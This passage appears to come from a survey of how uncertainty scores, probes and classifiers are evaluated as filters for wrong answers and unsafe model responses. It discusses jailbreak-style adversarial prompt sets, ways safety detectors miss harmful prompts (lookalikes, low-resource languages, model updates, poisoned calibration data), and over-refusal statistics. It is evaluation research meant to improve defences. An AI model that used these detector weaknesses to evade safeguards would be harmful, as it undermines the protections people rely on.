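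Larger models may be better at recognising unanswerable questions internally, even if their answer confidence doesn't identify these questions any better. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computed a margin between answering and refusing just before the model responds. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, this margin generally had a higher AUROC in larger models of the same family. At its natural cut-off of zero, an average of 27% of unanswerable inputs fell on the answering side, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

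### Prompts that check the premise

Instead of using probes, a developer can tell the model to watch for false premises. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 sound questions from CREPE and 120 with false premises. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

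Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction, and set the threshold so that 35% of them did.

| Which questions get the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 74% | 57% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% |
| The 35% picked by the probe | 42% | 14% |

The probe caught fewer false premises than the blanket instruction, so a fair comparison requires equal false-challenge rates. Giving the instruction to a random quarter of questions would lower false challenges to 14%, the probe's rate, but would catch only about 18% of the false premises, compared with the probe's 42%.

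On this balanced sample, the probe raised the precision of the challenges, meaning the share that were right, from 56% to 75%. Wagner says that the probe roughly triples precision, but the figure that reached three was the ratio of right challenges to wrong ones, up from 1.3. At CREPE's natural rate of one false premise in four questions, 30% of challenges would be right with the blanket instruction and 50% with the probe.

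With the instruction, a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them. With the probe, it challenged 41% of the false premises and 16% of the sound ones. Even a justified challenge may come with a wrong correction. When every question got the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for 47% of the false premises with Llama and 61% with Qwen.

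### Two thresholds with separate limits

Wagner's filter uses answer confidence to detect wrong answers and a probe to detect unanswerable questions. It shows an answer only if its confidence and the question's answerability score are each above a threshold. The filter would withhold a confident answer about Einstein's iPhone because the question would score too low on answerability. The question about sotorasib would score high enough, so the filter would withhold the wrong answer only if the model was unsure of it.

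In the main test, the filter had to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and show at most 50% of the wrong answers, with 90% confidence that it met both limits. Wagner chose the two thresholds on one part of SelfAware, used exact binomial bounds to check the limits on a second, and measured how many right answers the filter kept on a third.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter met both limits and kept 75% of right answers, a false-refusal rate of 25%. A single threshold on answer confidence also met both limits but kept only 31%. It had to be so strict to refuse enough unanswerable questions that it also refused most right answers. A third filter, which merged the two scores into one number before applying a threshold, kept 81%. However, a developer using it can't adjust the limit for one kind of failure without affecting the other.

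These percentages come from 16 right answers. The two-threshold filter kept 12 of them, the single threshold 5 and the merged score 13. The 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from 48% to 93%, so the merged score's lead of one answer is not evidence that it works better. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold filter kept an average of 59% of this model's right answers, compared with 75% on the original split, and met both limits in 68 of the splits.

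Results on the other models were mixed. On Qwen2.5 14B, the two-threshold filter kept 47% of right answers. Wagner calls it the only filter that met both limits on this model, but the detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also met them, keeping 35%. On the three smaller models, the two-threshold filter did not meet both limits in the main test.

The limit of 50% for wrong answers is also very loose. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% of the answerable questions right. Out of 100 such questions, the filter would show about 32 right answers and could show up to 29 wrong ones within the limit. Wagner had too little data to confirm a much tighter limit. The second part of the data had only 18 wrong answers for this model, and even refusing all 18 would guarantee only that the filter shows at most 15% of wrong answers.

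## Experiments on unsafe responses

A model may give dangerous instructions with low uncertainty, so there is no obvious reason to expect high uncertainty scores for unsafe responses. Tomani and colleagues nevertheless used such scores to detect most of the unsafe responses from one version of Llama 2. But nearly all the responses they counted as good were already refusals. Later experiments used harmless requests as the good cases, mostly to test classifiers and probes trained to recognise harm.

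### Three versions of Llama 2

Tomani and colleagues used AttaQ and AutoDAN, two public sets of adversarial prompts meant to draw harmful responses. They compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: the base model; Vicuna, which other researchers had trained further on about 125,000 conversations shared by users; and the chat model, which Meta trained with human feedback. The table gives the share of each model's responses that were safe before any filtering, and the AUROC of each score for detecting the unsafe ones.

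| Prompts | Model | Safe | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | Hedge words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttaQ | Base | 7.4% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| AttaQ | Vicuna | 54.1% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AttaQ | Chat | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| AutoDAN | Base | 9.0% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 11.5% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
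| AutoDAN | Chat | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Uncertainty was a useful signal of unsafe responses on both sets only for the chat model. For the other two models, most scores were close to chance. Semantic entropy scored well below chance on AutoDAN, which means that these models' unsafe responses there usually had lower semantic entropy than their safe ones.

For the chat model, a threshold on negative log-likelihood removed 99% of the unsafe AutoDAN responses at a false-refusal rate of 10%. On AttaQ, it removed 70% at a false-refusal rate of 30%. Tomani and colleagues also reported one point on each accuracy–rejection curve, at a rejection rate of 10%. The conversion formulas make all four points comparable.

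| Prompts | Rejection rate | Safe share before | Safe share after | Unsafe responses refused | Safe responses refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 92.5% | 99.4% | 93% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 17% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 99% | 10% |
| AttaQ | 10% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 44% | 7% |
| AttaQ | 33% | 92.1% | 96.5% | 70% | 30% |

To remove 70% of the unsafe AttaQ responses, the filter has to refuse a third of all responses. Out of 1,000, it would refuse 332, of which 55 are unsafe.

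The paper's abstract describes these results as an increase in safety of 70% up to 99%, but those figures are removal rates. The share of safe responses rose by about 4 percentage points on AttaQ and 7 on AutoDAN, and could not have risen by more than 8 on either, because over 92% of the responses were already safe.

The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the curves. In the main text, the shares of safe responses, 92.1% and 92.5%, are for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the accuracy–rejection curves start from the same values. But according to an appendix, those curves come from the 70-billion-parameter model and the ROC curves from the smaller one. The two rows for each set of prompts may therefore describe different models.

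The main text and the appendix also describe the AutoDAN ROC curve differently. The main text gives 99% removal at 10% false refusals, whereas the appendix gives almost 100% removal with almost no false refusals. The converted point, 93% removal at 3% false refusals, fits the main text better if it comes from the same model.

### What counted as safe

Tomani and colleagues labelled responses with a keyword rule from two earlier papers, one of them by Zou and colleagues. *Speak Easy* (2025), which also cites the Zou paper, describes the check as a search for "predefined refusal strings", the stock phrases a model uses to decline a request. Such a rule labels a response safe if it contains one of these phrases and unsafe otherwise.

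On AutoDAN, the keyword rule labelled the same responses safe as the majority of the three people who judged each one. This means every safe response in that test was a refusal by the model. When the filter wrongly refuses one of these, the user gets one refusal instead of another, so the 10% false-refusal rate does not harm users.

A filter that searched for the same refusal phrases and refused every response without them would have an AUROC of 1 in this experiment. It would be useless on ordinary prompts, because a recipe or a history lesson doesn't normally contain a refusal phrase, so the filter would refuse nearly everything. Since all the prompts in the experiment were adversarial, its results can't distinguish a good safety filter from this one.

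Negative log-likelihood could fail in a similar way, because it grows with length. If each token contributes 0.1 on average, a 40-token refusal scores 4 and a helpful 300-token answer scores 30. Any threshold between these values blocks the helpful answer. The AttaQ and AutoDAN curves don't show the false-refusal rate for ordinary users.

The keyword rule may also explain why only the chat model gave a signal. *Safety Instincts* (2025) measured the average entropy per token in responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts. In all four safety-trained models tested, refusals had lower entropy than harmful responses, by 0.37 to 0.68. A model that has learned to decline in much the same words each time gives those words high probability. When an adversarial prompt gets past the training, the model's wording is less formulaic and its uncertainty rises.

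A model can decline often without showing this gap. Vicuna declined 54% of the AttaQ prompts by the keyword rule, but no score did better than chance on its responses. Tomani and colleagues conclude that human feedback made the model trained on it more aware of its uncertainty about safety. Their data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the feedback made refusals unusually predictable.

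### A different judge

Tomani and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with the safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge. It labelled all the AutoDAN responses safe, including the 7.5% that people had found unsafe. The removal rate is undefined when no outputs are labelled unsafe, so a ROC curve could not be drawn from these labels.

On AttaQ, the change of judge had a large effect on some scores for the chat model and almost none on others.

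| Score | AUROC, keyword labels | AUROC, Llama Guard labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Hedge words | 0.51 | 0.92 |

A developer using keyword labels would have no reason to prefer one statistical score to another, but when Llama Guard labels the responses, negative log-likelihood is almost perfect and semantic entropy is nearly useless.

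Response length may explain part of this. Negative log-likelihood and the hedge-word count come from the response itself and tend to grow with its length, while the two entropies come from separate samples. If Llama Guard mostly flagged long, detailed responses, the first two scores would do well for that reason alone. Tomani and colleagues also don't report how many responses were flagged, and the number may have been very small.

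Neither judge is clearly right. The keyword rule counts a harmless reply as unsafe if the model does not decline, and Tomani and colleagues did not check the rule against human judgments on AttaQ. Llama Guard is meant to judge the content, but it missed every unsafe response in the one set that people checked.

### Uncertainty and danger

*LightDefense* (2025) scored users' queries instead of the model's responses and found that uncertainty fell as harmfulness rose, with a correlation of −0.86. The paper suggests that harmful queries tend to use specific, unambiguous language, and its proposed defence treats *low* uncertainty as the sign of an attack. High uncertainty therefore does not indicate danger in every kind of text, and a developer who refused high-uncertainty queries, as Tomani and colleagues do with responses, would refuse the wrong ones.

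Semantic entropy also failed as a detector of adversarial prompts in a 2025 experiment that AI agents designed and ran almost entirely by themselves (Trehan and Chopra, 2026, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*). The title of the resulting paper, *The Consistency Confound*, points to a likely reason. If a well-trained model declines a harmful prompt the same way every time, its semantic entropy is low for exactly the prompts that the detector should flag. The evidence is limited because the agents used a nonstandard variant of semantic entropy and tested few model families.

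In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted hidden states from partway through the network into next-token predictions and computed the entropy of those predictions at each token of the prompt. The average entropy separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.89 for Qwen3 8B and 0.62 for Gemma 7B.

The *direction* in which entropy moved from one token to the next worked much better for two of the models. For Llama, the share of steps at which entropy fell gave an average AUROC of 0.94 over six pairings of a harmful and a harmless set of prompts. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC fell to 0.35.

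| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

An AUROC of 0.35 means that a harmless lookalike scores above a harmful prompt about two times in three. Reversing the score would improve this ranking but worsen the one in the other comparison. The score seems to depend on how a prompt is written rather than on the request it contains. Nikolenko and colleagues call the score comparative, meaning that its values only make sense relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts.

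An uncertainty score can therefore be useful on one model's responses without measuring how harmful they are. It may instead distinguish stock refusals from other responses, or one writing style from another. A developer who wants to detect harm has better reason to start with a score trained on harmful examples, though its measured performance also depends on the harmless examples used to test it.

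### How the harmless examples change the result

Harmless test prompts range from school algebra to questions that a security engineer and an attacker might ask in the same words. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports false-refusal rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for a probe on the responses of two models. The harmless responses answered mathematics problems, programming exercises and general questions. Only a very poor filter would confuse these with dangerous material, so the low rates are little evidence of how the probe would handle harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

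*PGuard* (2026) tested a family of filters on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and on real harmless text traffic. Versions of the filter refused between 6% and 15% of queries on average in the two prompt sets, and between 3.7% and 5.1% in the real traffic. Borderline sets therefore exaggerate how often a typical user gets a false refusal.

Kramár and colleagues fixed one threshold and measured refusals separately for each kind of prompt. The table shows the results for the probe they selected to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

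| Kind of prompt | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless: ordinary coding requests | 0.7% |
| Harmless: very long coding requests | 1.2% |
| Harmless: security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% |
| Harmless: long conversations about security | 11.5% |
| Attack: short requests | 91.4% |
| Attack: very long requests | 97.0% |
| Attack: conversations that turn malicious | 73.8% |
| Attack: requests altered by known methods | 97.6% |
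| Attack: requests rewritten by another model | 57.5% |

Any harmless row can be paired with any attack row, so this one threshold has twenty operating points. The best-looking pair has 97.6% removal and 0.7% false refusals, and the worst has 57.5% removal and 11.5% false refusals.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the rate of false refusals on ordinary prompts and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false refusal. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, it would count for about 100 times as much. False refusals on borderline security questions had a weight of only 2, which did not affect the threshold because the data used to choose it contained no such questions.

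Strict limits on false refusals still lead to many missed detections when the cases are hard to tell apart. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes that detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of them and the best language-model classifier found 55%. The probes did much better at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, but few services could refuse that many good requests. The paper suggests using such probes as part of a larger system and concludes that they can't work alone where false positives directly affect users.

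*CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity work, tested a fast classifier on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that look adversarial. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.966. At one threshold, it removed 88.9% of the harmful requests with a false-refusal rate of 6.7%. At a lower threshold, it removed 95.5% with a false-refusal rate of 16.2%. The lower threshold caught more than half of the harmful requests that the first one missed, but it more than doubled the false refusals.

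The same paper tried sending the doubtful third of requests to a slower language model for a second opinion. The combination removed 94.4% of unsafe responses at a false-refusal rate of 14.8%. This result lies almost exactly on the straight line between the fast classifier's two points, so a developer could get nearly the same result without the slower model by choosing at random between the two thresholds for each request. The slower model alone did better, removing 96.7% at the same false-refusal rate, though on a smaller sample.

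These comparisons depend on only 210 harmless requests. A rate of 6.7% means 14 false refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. Sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples can't be used for a limit of 1%, because a single false refusal would exceed it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the entry blank for such sets.

Recalibrating a filter on borderline prompts may make it miss most of the harmful prompts it previously removed. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi rephrased 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench and gave them to five released safety classifiers. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of the rephrased prompts. Punjabi then calibrated a separate threshold for each prompt, which brought the false-refusal rates to 11–23%. On a separate set of harmful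 prompts, the removal rates fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

Four of the five classifiers ended with a removal rate of 10% to 14%, which is no higher than the range of their false-refusal rates, so a random score would do about as well. This shows that holding down false refusals on borderline prompts can leave a filter with very little effect. It doesn't prove that the classifiers are useless, because another way of setting the threshold might keep more of their ability to separate the two groups.

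### Harmful requests that fail

A filter on requests has to act before the model responds, so researchers usually label a request by its intent. But the model declines many harmful requests even without a filter. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked which harmful requests a filter stops. They gave 100 adversarial requests with harmful intent to Llama 3.1 8B, and 27 drew a harmful response. They then applied a filter based on the model's internal signals, at two thresholds.

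| | 5.7% false refusals | 11.1% false refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attempts refused | 31 of 73 (42%) | 59 of 73 (81%) |
| Successful attempts refused | 4 of 27 (15%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| All attempts refused | 35% | 67% |

The stricter setting removes two thirds of the bad requests when requests are judged by intent, but less than a third when they are judged by outcome. The filter mostly blocked attempts that the model would have declined anyway.

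At the 5.7% setting, the uncertainty threshold stopped 2.6 times as many successful attempts as random refusals would have. There were only 27 successes, so the gap between the two removal rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 9 to 45 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues also trained a score on the outcomes, using the same internal signals. They set it to let through as many of the 100 requests as the original filter did at its 5.7% setting. Of the requests that passed, 6% led to a harmful response, compared with 35% for the original filter. The internal signals therefore contained information about the outcomes, but the original score detected something else. Labelling responses, as Tomani and colleagues did, avoids this mismatch because the label describes what the model wrote.

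### New datasets, languages and model versions

A safety classifier can also score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Several of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to classify the prompt. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing.

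The drop in AUROC means that the probe ranked 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%, 22 times as many. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

Prompt length can have an even larger effect. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe caught 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of very long ones. Another design caught all the very long attacks but refused 82% of very long harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues trained both on short prompts only. They trained the probe in the table above the same way, but designed it to handle long prompts.

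Changing the language of the prompts may shift the scores without changing their ranking. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages, with no filter. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, but 43.9% in six languages with little text on the web, such as Khmer and Yoruba. They still refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in those six languages.

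Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness score from the models' hidden states, using the difference between the average harmful and average harmless prompt in the widely used languages. In most of the other languages, this score still had an AUROC above 0.85, even where the model often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower in the six languages with little text, so a threshold set in English would miss more of them.

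Aziz and colleagues often found a better threshold using one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language. They chose the threshold to balance missed harmful prompts against harmless prompts wrongly flagged, which is less strict than capping false refusals and takes far fewer examples.

Updating the model can also move the scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold for a false-refusal rate of 1%, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. The false-refusal rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one.

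In the worst case, the false-refusal rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 tests, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed this increase. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the ROC curve unchanged but puts more harmless prompts above the threshold.

The false-refusal rate is easy to correct after a model update if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the resulting scores to set a new threshold. This returned the false-refusal rate to its target in all nine first-phase tests, including the eight in which it had at least doubled. The method needed no new labels, but it depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high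 that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

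## Studies of how labels and summary numbers distort the curves

Shire and Kim found that a model update can raise the false-refusal rate while barely changing the AUROC. Two filters can also have the same AUROC but behave very differently at the threshold a developer would use. Other summary numbers leave out other information, and every curve depends on labels that may be wrong and test sets that may be small.

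### Equal areas, unequal filters

Suppose the ROC curve of Filter A runs straight from the bottom left corner to a false-refusal rate of 1% and a removal rate of 50%, then straight to the top right corner. The curve of Filter B has the same form but bends at a false-refusal rate of 40% and a removal rate of 89%. The area under a curve with one bend at (*F*, *T*) is (1 + *T* − *F*)/2, which is 0.745 for both filters.

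| False-refusal rate | Removed by Filter A | Removed by Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 22% |
| 40% | 70% | 89% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 responses are bad and the developer allows a false-refusal rate of 1%, each filter refuses 990 good responses. Filter A also refuses 500 bad ones, and Filter B refuses 22. Filter B is better only at false-refusal rates above 29%, which few services could accept.

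The AUROC is the average removal rate over all false-refusal rates from 0% to 100%. A developer who caps false refusals at 1% can't use 99% of that range. A *partial area* averages over only the relevant range. Over false-refusal rates from 0% to 10%, Filter A removes 50% of bad responses on average, Filter B removes 11%, and a random score would remove 5%. From 0% to 1%, the averages are 25%, 1.1% and 0.5%, so a partial area is hard to interpret unless the paper states its range.

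A developer who already knows the cap on false refusals can skip the averaging and look up the removal rate at that cap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reported its results this way. However, a single point near the left edge of the curve is less precise than an area because it depends on very few good responses.

### Confident errors and the risk–coverage area

The risk–coverage area can give confident errors much more weight than other errors. According to Zhou and colleagues, an error in a large test set has a weight of −ln *s*, where *s* is the share of responses with higher confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking therefore has a weight of 0.69, while an error with only 1% of responses ranked above it has a weight of 4.6, almost seven times as high.

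Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weighting is excessive and can rank a worse system above a better one. The table illustrates this with ten answers, numbered from most to least confident.

| Positions of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | Risk–coverage area | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
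| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.165 |

A lower risk–coverage area is supposed to be better. Moving the two errors from the ends of the ranking (positions 1 and 10) to the middle halves the area, though the accuracy and the AUROC stay the same. With errors at positions 4, 5 and 6, the model is less accurate and its score is worse than random, but the area is still lower than with errors at 1 and 10. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve has the same fault, since it is 1 minus the risk–coverage area.

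This happens because the error rate is divided by the number of answers shown. When the filter shows only one answer and it is wrong, the error rate is 100%, and the average gives this the same weight as the error rate at any other setting. Few developers would refuse 90% of all answers, but one who did would have good reason to worry about the error at position 1.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of bad responses shown by the number of *all* responses, which is the rate that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cap. They plot this rate against coverage and call the area under the curve the AUGRC (area under the generalized risk–coverage curve). Lower is better. If *acc* is the accuracy without a filter,

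AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *acc* · (1 − *acc*) + (1 − *acc*)² / 2

In the earlier example with six good and four bad responses, *acc* is 0.6 and the AUROC is 20/24. The first term is 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the second is 0.16/2 = 0.08, so the AUGRC is 0.12. Averaged over all rejection rates, 12% of the model's responses are both bad and reach the user. A random score would give 0.20 and a perfect one 0.08.

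The table of refusals for that example gives the same result. As the filter refuses one response at a time, the number of bad responses it still shows, out of ten, goes 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the area under the line through these points is 0.12. Straight lines between points are correct here, unlike on an accuracy–rejection curve, because the denominator is always ten.

Traub and colleagues also interpret the AUGRC as the probability that, of two responses drawn at random, either both are bad or only one is bad and it has the higher confidence. In the example this probability is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, but the AUGRC is half that, 0.12.

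The formula also implies that, for a single model, the AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as the AUROC, because *acc* is fixed. Filters A and B would therefore tie again. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where part of the range is irrelevant.

The study tested how much the choice of measure matters on six sets of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers, with 13 confidence scores. Switching from the area under the risk–coverage curve to the AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six sets. To check that this was not due to chance, the study resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the rankings, which were stable under both measures. Some of the scores came from classifiers trained in different ways, so both accuracy and ranking quality varied.

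On the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, one system had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, but a worse risk–coverage area. Four of its 446 errors, all among the most confident 27% of predictions, accounted for much of the worse area. The photographs that produced the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. The risk–coverage area can therefore exaggerate the effect of a labelling mistake that makes a confident correct answer look like an error.

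### Errors that differ in cost

A wrong answer to an algebra exercise counts the same as a wrong drug dose in all these areas. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that two systems with the same accuracy and risk–coverage area can do different amounts of harm.

The proof swaps the positions of two errors in a confidence ranking. Suppose two systems each give four answers, which are right, wrong, right and wrong in order of decreasing confidence. One wrong answer is an algebra slip with a penalty of 1, and the other is a drug dose with a penalty of 20. The careful system is more confident in the algebra slip, and the careless system is more confident in the drug dose.

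| Answers refused | Harm from the careful system | Harm from the careless system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both systems rank right and wrong answers in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve and accuracy–rejection curve. But if the filter refuses one or two answers, the careless system does 20 times as much harm. The AUGRC could differ between them if its user replaced the count of errors with the harm they do, although someone would first have to estimate that harm.

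Lei and colleagues set a penalty for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions. Half the questions are answerable and come from 17 existing test sets, and half come from AbstentionBench and call for refusal. Several language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. The penalties calculated from these choices range from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses the penalty for that question. Their summary number, UtilityAUC, averages the points over all rejection rates and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best.

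Under these rules, one confidence threshold cannot suit every question. Answering an answerable question is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for an error. This minimum is 86% at *L* = 20 and zero at the median penalty, where even a wild guess is no worse than a refusal.

Among the 20 models tested, those with higher accuracy did not reliably have a higher UtilityAUC. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of any model, but its UtilityAUC was 0.730, slightly below the 0.735 of the older GPT-5, which answered 61% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

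To support their theorem, Lei and colleagues also cite three models with nearly the same accuracy on answerable questions. The published rates allow a closer look at these models.

| Model | Right, answerable questions | Wrong, answerable questions | Answered when refusal was due | UtilityAUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | 13% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61% | 22% | 12% | 0.76 |
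| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 21% | 18% | 0.75 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash made far fewer errors, so it would probably have done better even if all errors were weighted equally. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unequal weights. It also used only whether the model answered or refused as the score, which leaves two large groups of tied scores. On a sample of 3,000 questions, using the model's stated confidence instead raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for all five models tested.

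The penalties are uncertain. When 25 students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The penalty for an unnecessary refusal is also a choice. The order of the 20 models changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but substantially for penalties of 16 or more.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Even a well-chosen summary number goes wrong if the labels do. The simplest case is a judge that makes mistakes at random. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a formula for test sets with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. If the judge reverses each label with probability *p*,

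measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With *p* = 10%, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better score stays ahead, but by less.

The damage is much greater when bad outputs are rare. A more general formula comes from Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, and simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*g* + *w* − 1)

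Here *g* is the share of outputs labelled good that are good, and *w* is the share of outputs labelled bad that are bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the judge gets 5% of labels wrong. It labels 19 of the bad outputs correctly but also labels 49 good ones as bad, so *w* is only 19/68, or 28%. A true AUROC of 0.95 then appears as 0.63, and a filter that really removes 90% of bad outputs at a false-refusal rate of 1% would appear to remove 26%.

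### Mistakes that depend on length

Random mistakes by the judge shrink every score's apparent advantage, but they don't favour one score over another. Santilli and colleagues show that mistakes correlated with a score can favour some scores over others, and that response length often causes such a correlation.

ROUGE-L, a common automatic judge, compares the words of a response with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the response "Paris" gets 1, the highest mark, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the usual pass mark of 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues used when they introduced semantic entropy, ROUGE-L labels the full sentence wrong. Negative log-likelihood, used as an uncertainty score, also tends to be higher for longer responses, so it can appear to have detected an error in the sentence when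 there is none.

Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long. A filter that refuses every long answer removes 50% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, so it is no better than chance. Now suppose the answers and the filter stay the same, but the judge labels 20 of the 50 long right answers as wrong. Of the 120 answers labelled wrong, 70 are long, and of the 80 labelled right, 30 are long. The filter now appears to remove 58% of wrong answers at a false-refusal rate of 38%, and the AUROC of length as a score rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the score were instead higher for short answers, the same labels would lower its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.40.

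Santilli and colleagues tested seven judges and eight uncertainty scores on four models and four sets of questions. They included response length as a baseline. Length did about as well as serious uncertainty scores when the judges compared words or numerical representations of text, but it came last when the judges were based on language models trained or prompted to compare answers.

They had four people rate each of 450 answers to find out which judges to trust. The language-model judges agreed best with people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the reference's words appear in the response. Tomani and colleagues used a similar rule for wrong answers. Rules like these don't penalise long answers, but a response can pass by listing several possible answers, including the right one.

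Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge and checking it against human judgments for each new task. They warn that the judge's mistakes may still be correlated with an uncertainty score if the same model produces both. Length is only one possible cause of such a correlation. Rare words can make a model less certain and also make a word-matching judge more likely to mark its answer wrong. Properties of the questions can have a similar effect, as in SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions contain telltale vocabulary.

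### Choosing among judges

A researcher who tries several language-model judges can make almost any score look good. *Addressing Pitfalls* compared 14 scores twice, first using the average of many judges and then using the judge that gave each score its best result.

| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
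| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

Some judges fail for trivial reasons. Widely used software for BLEU, another word-matching measure, gives a score of zero to any answer of fewer than four words. Most reference answers in these tests have one or two words, so even a perfect match usually scores zero.

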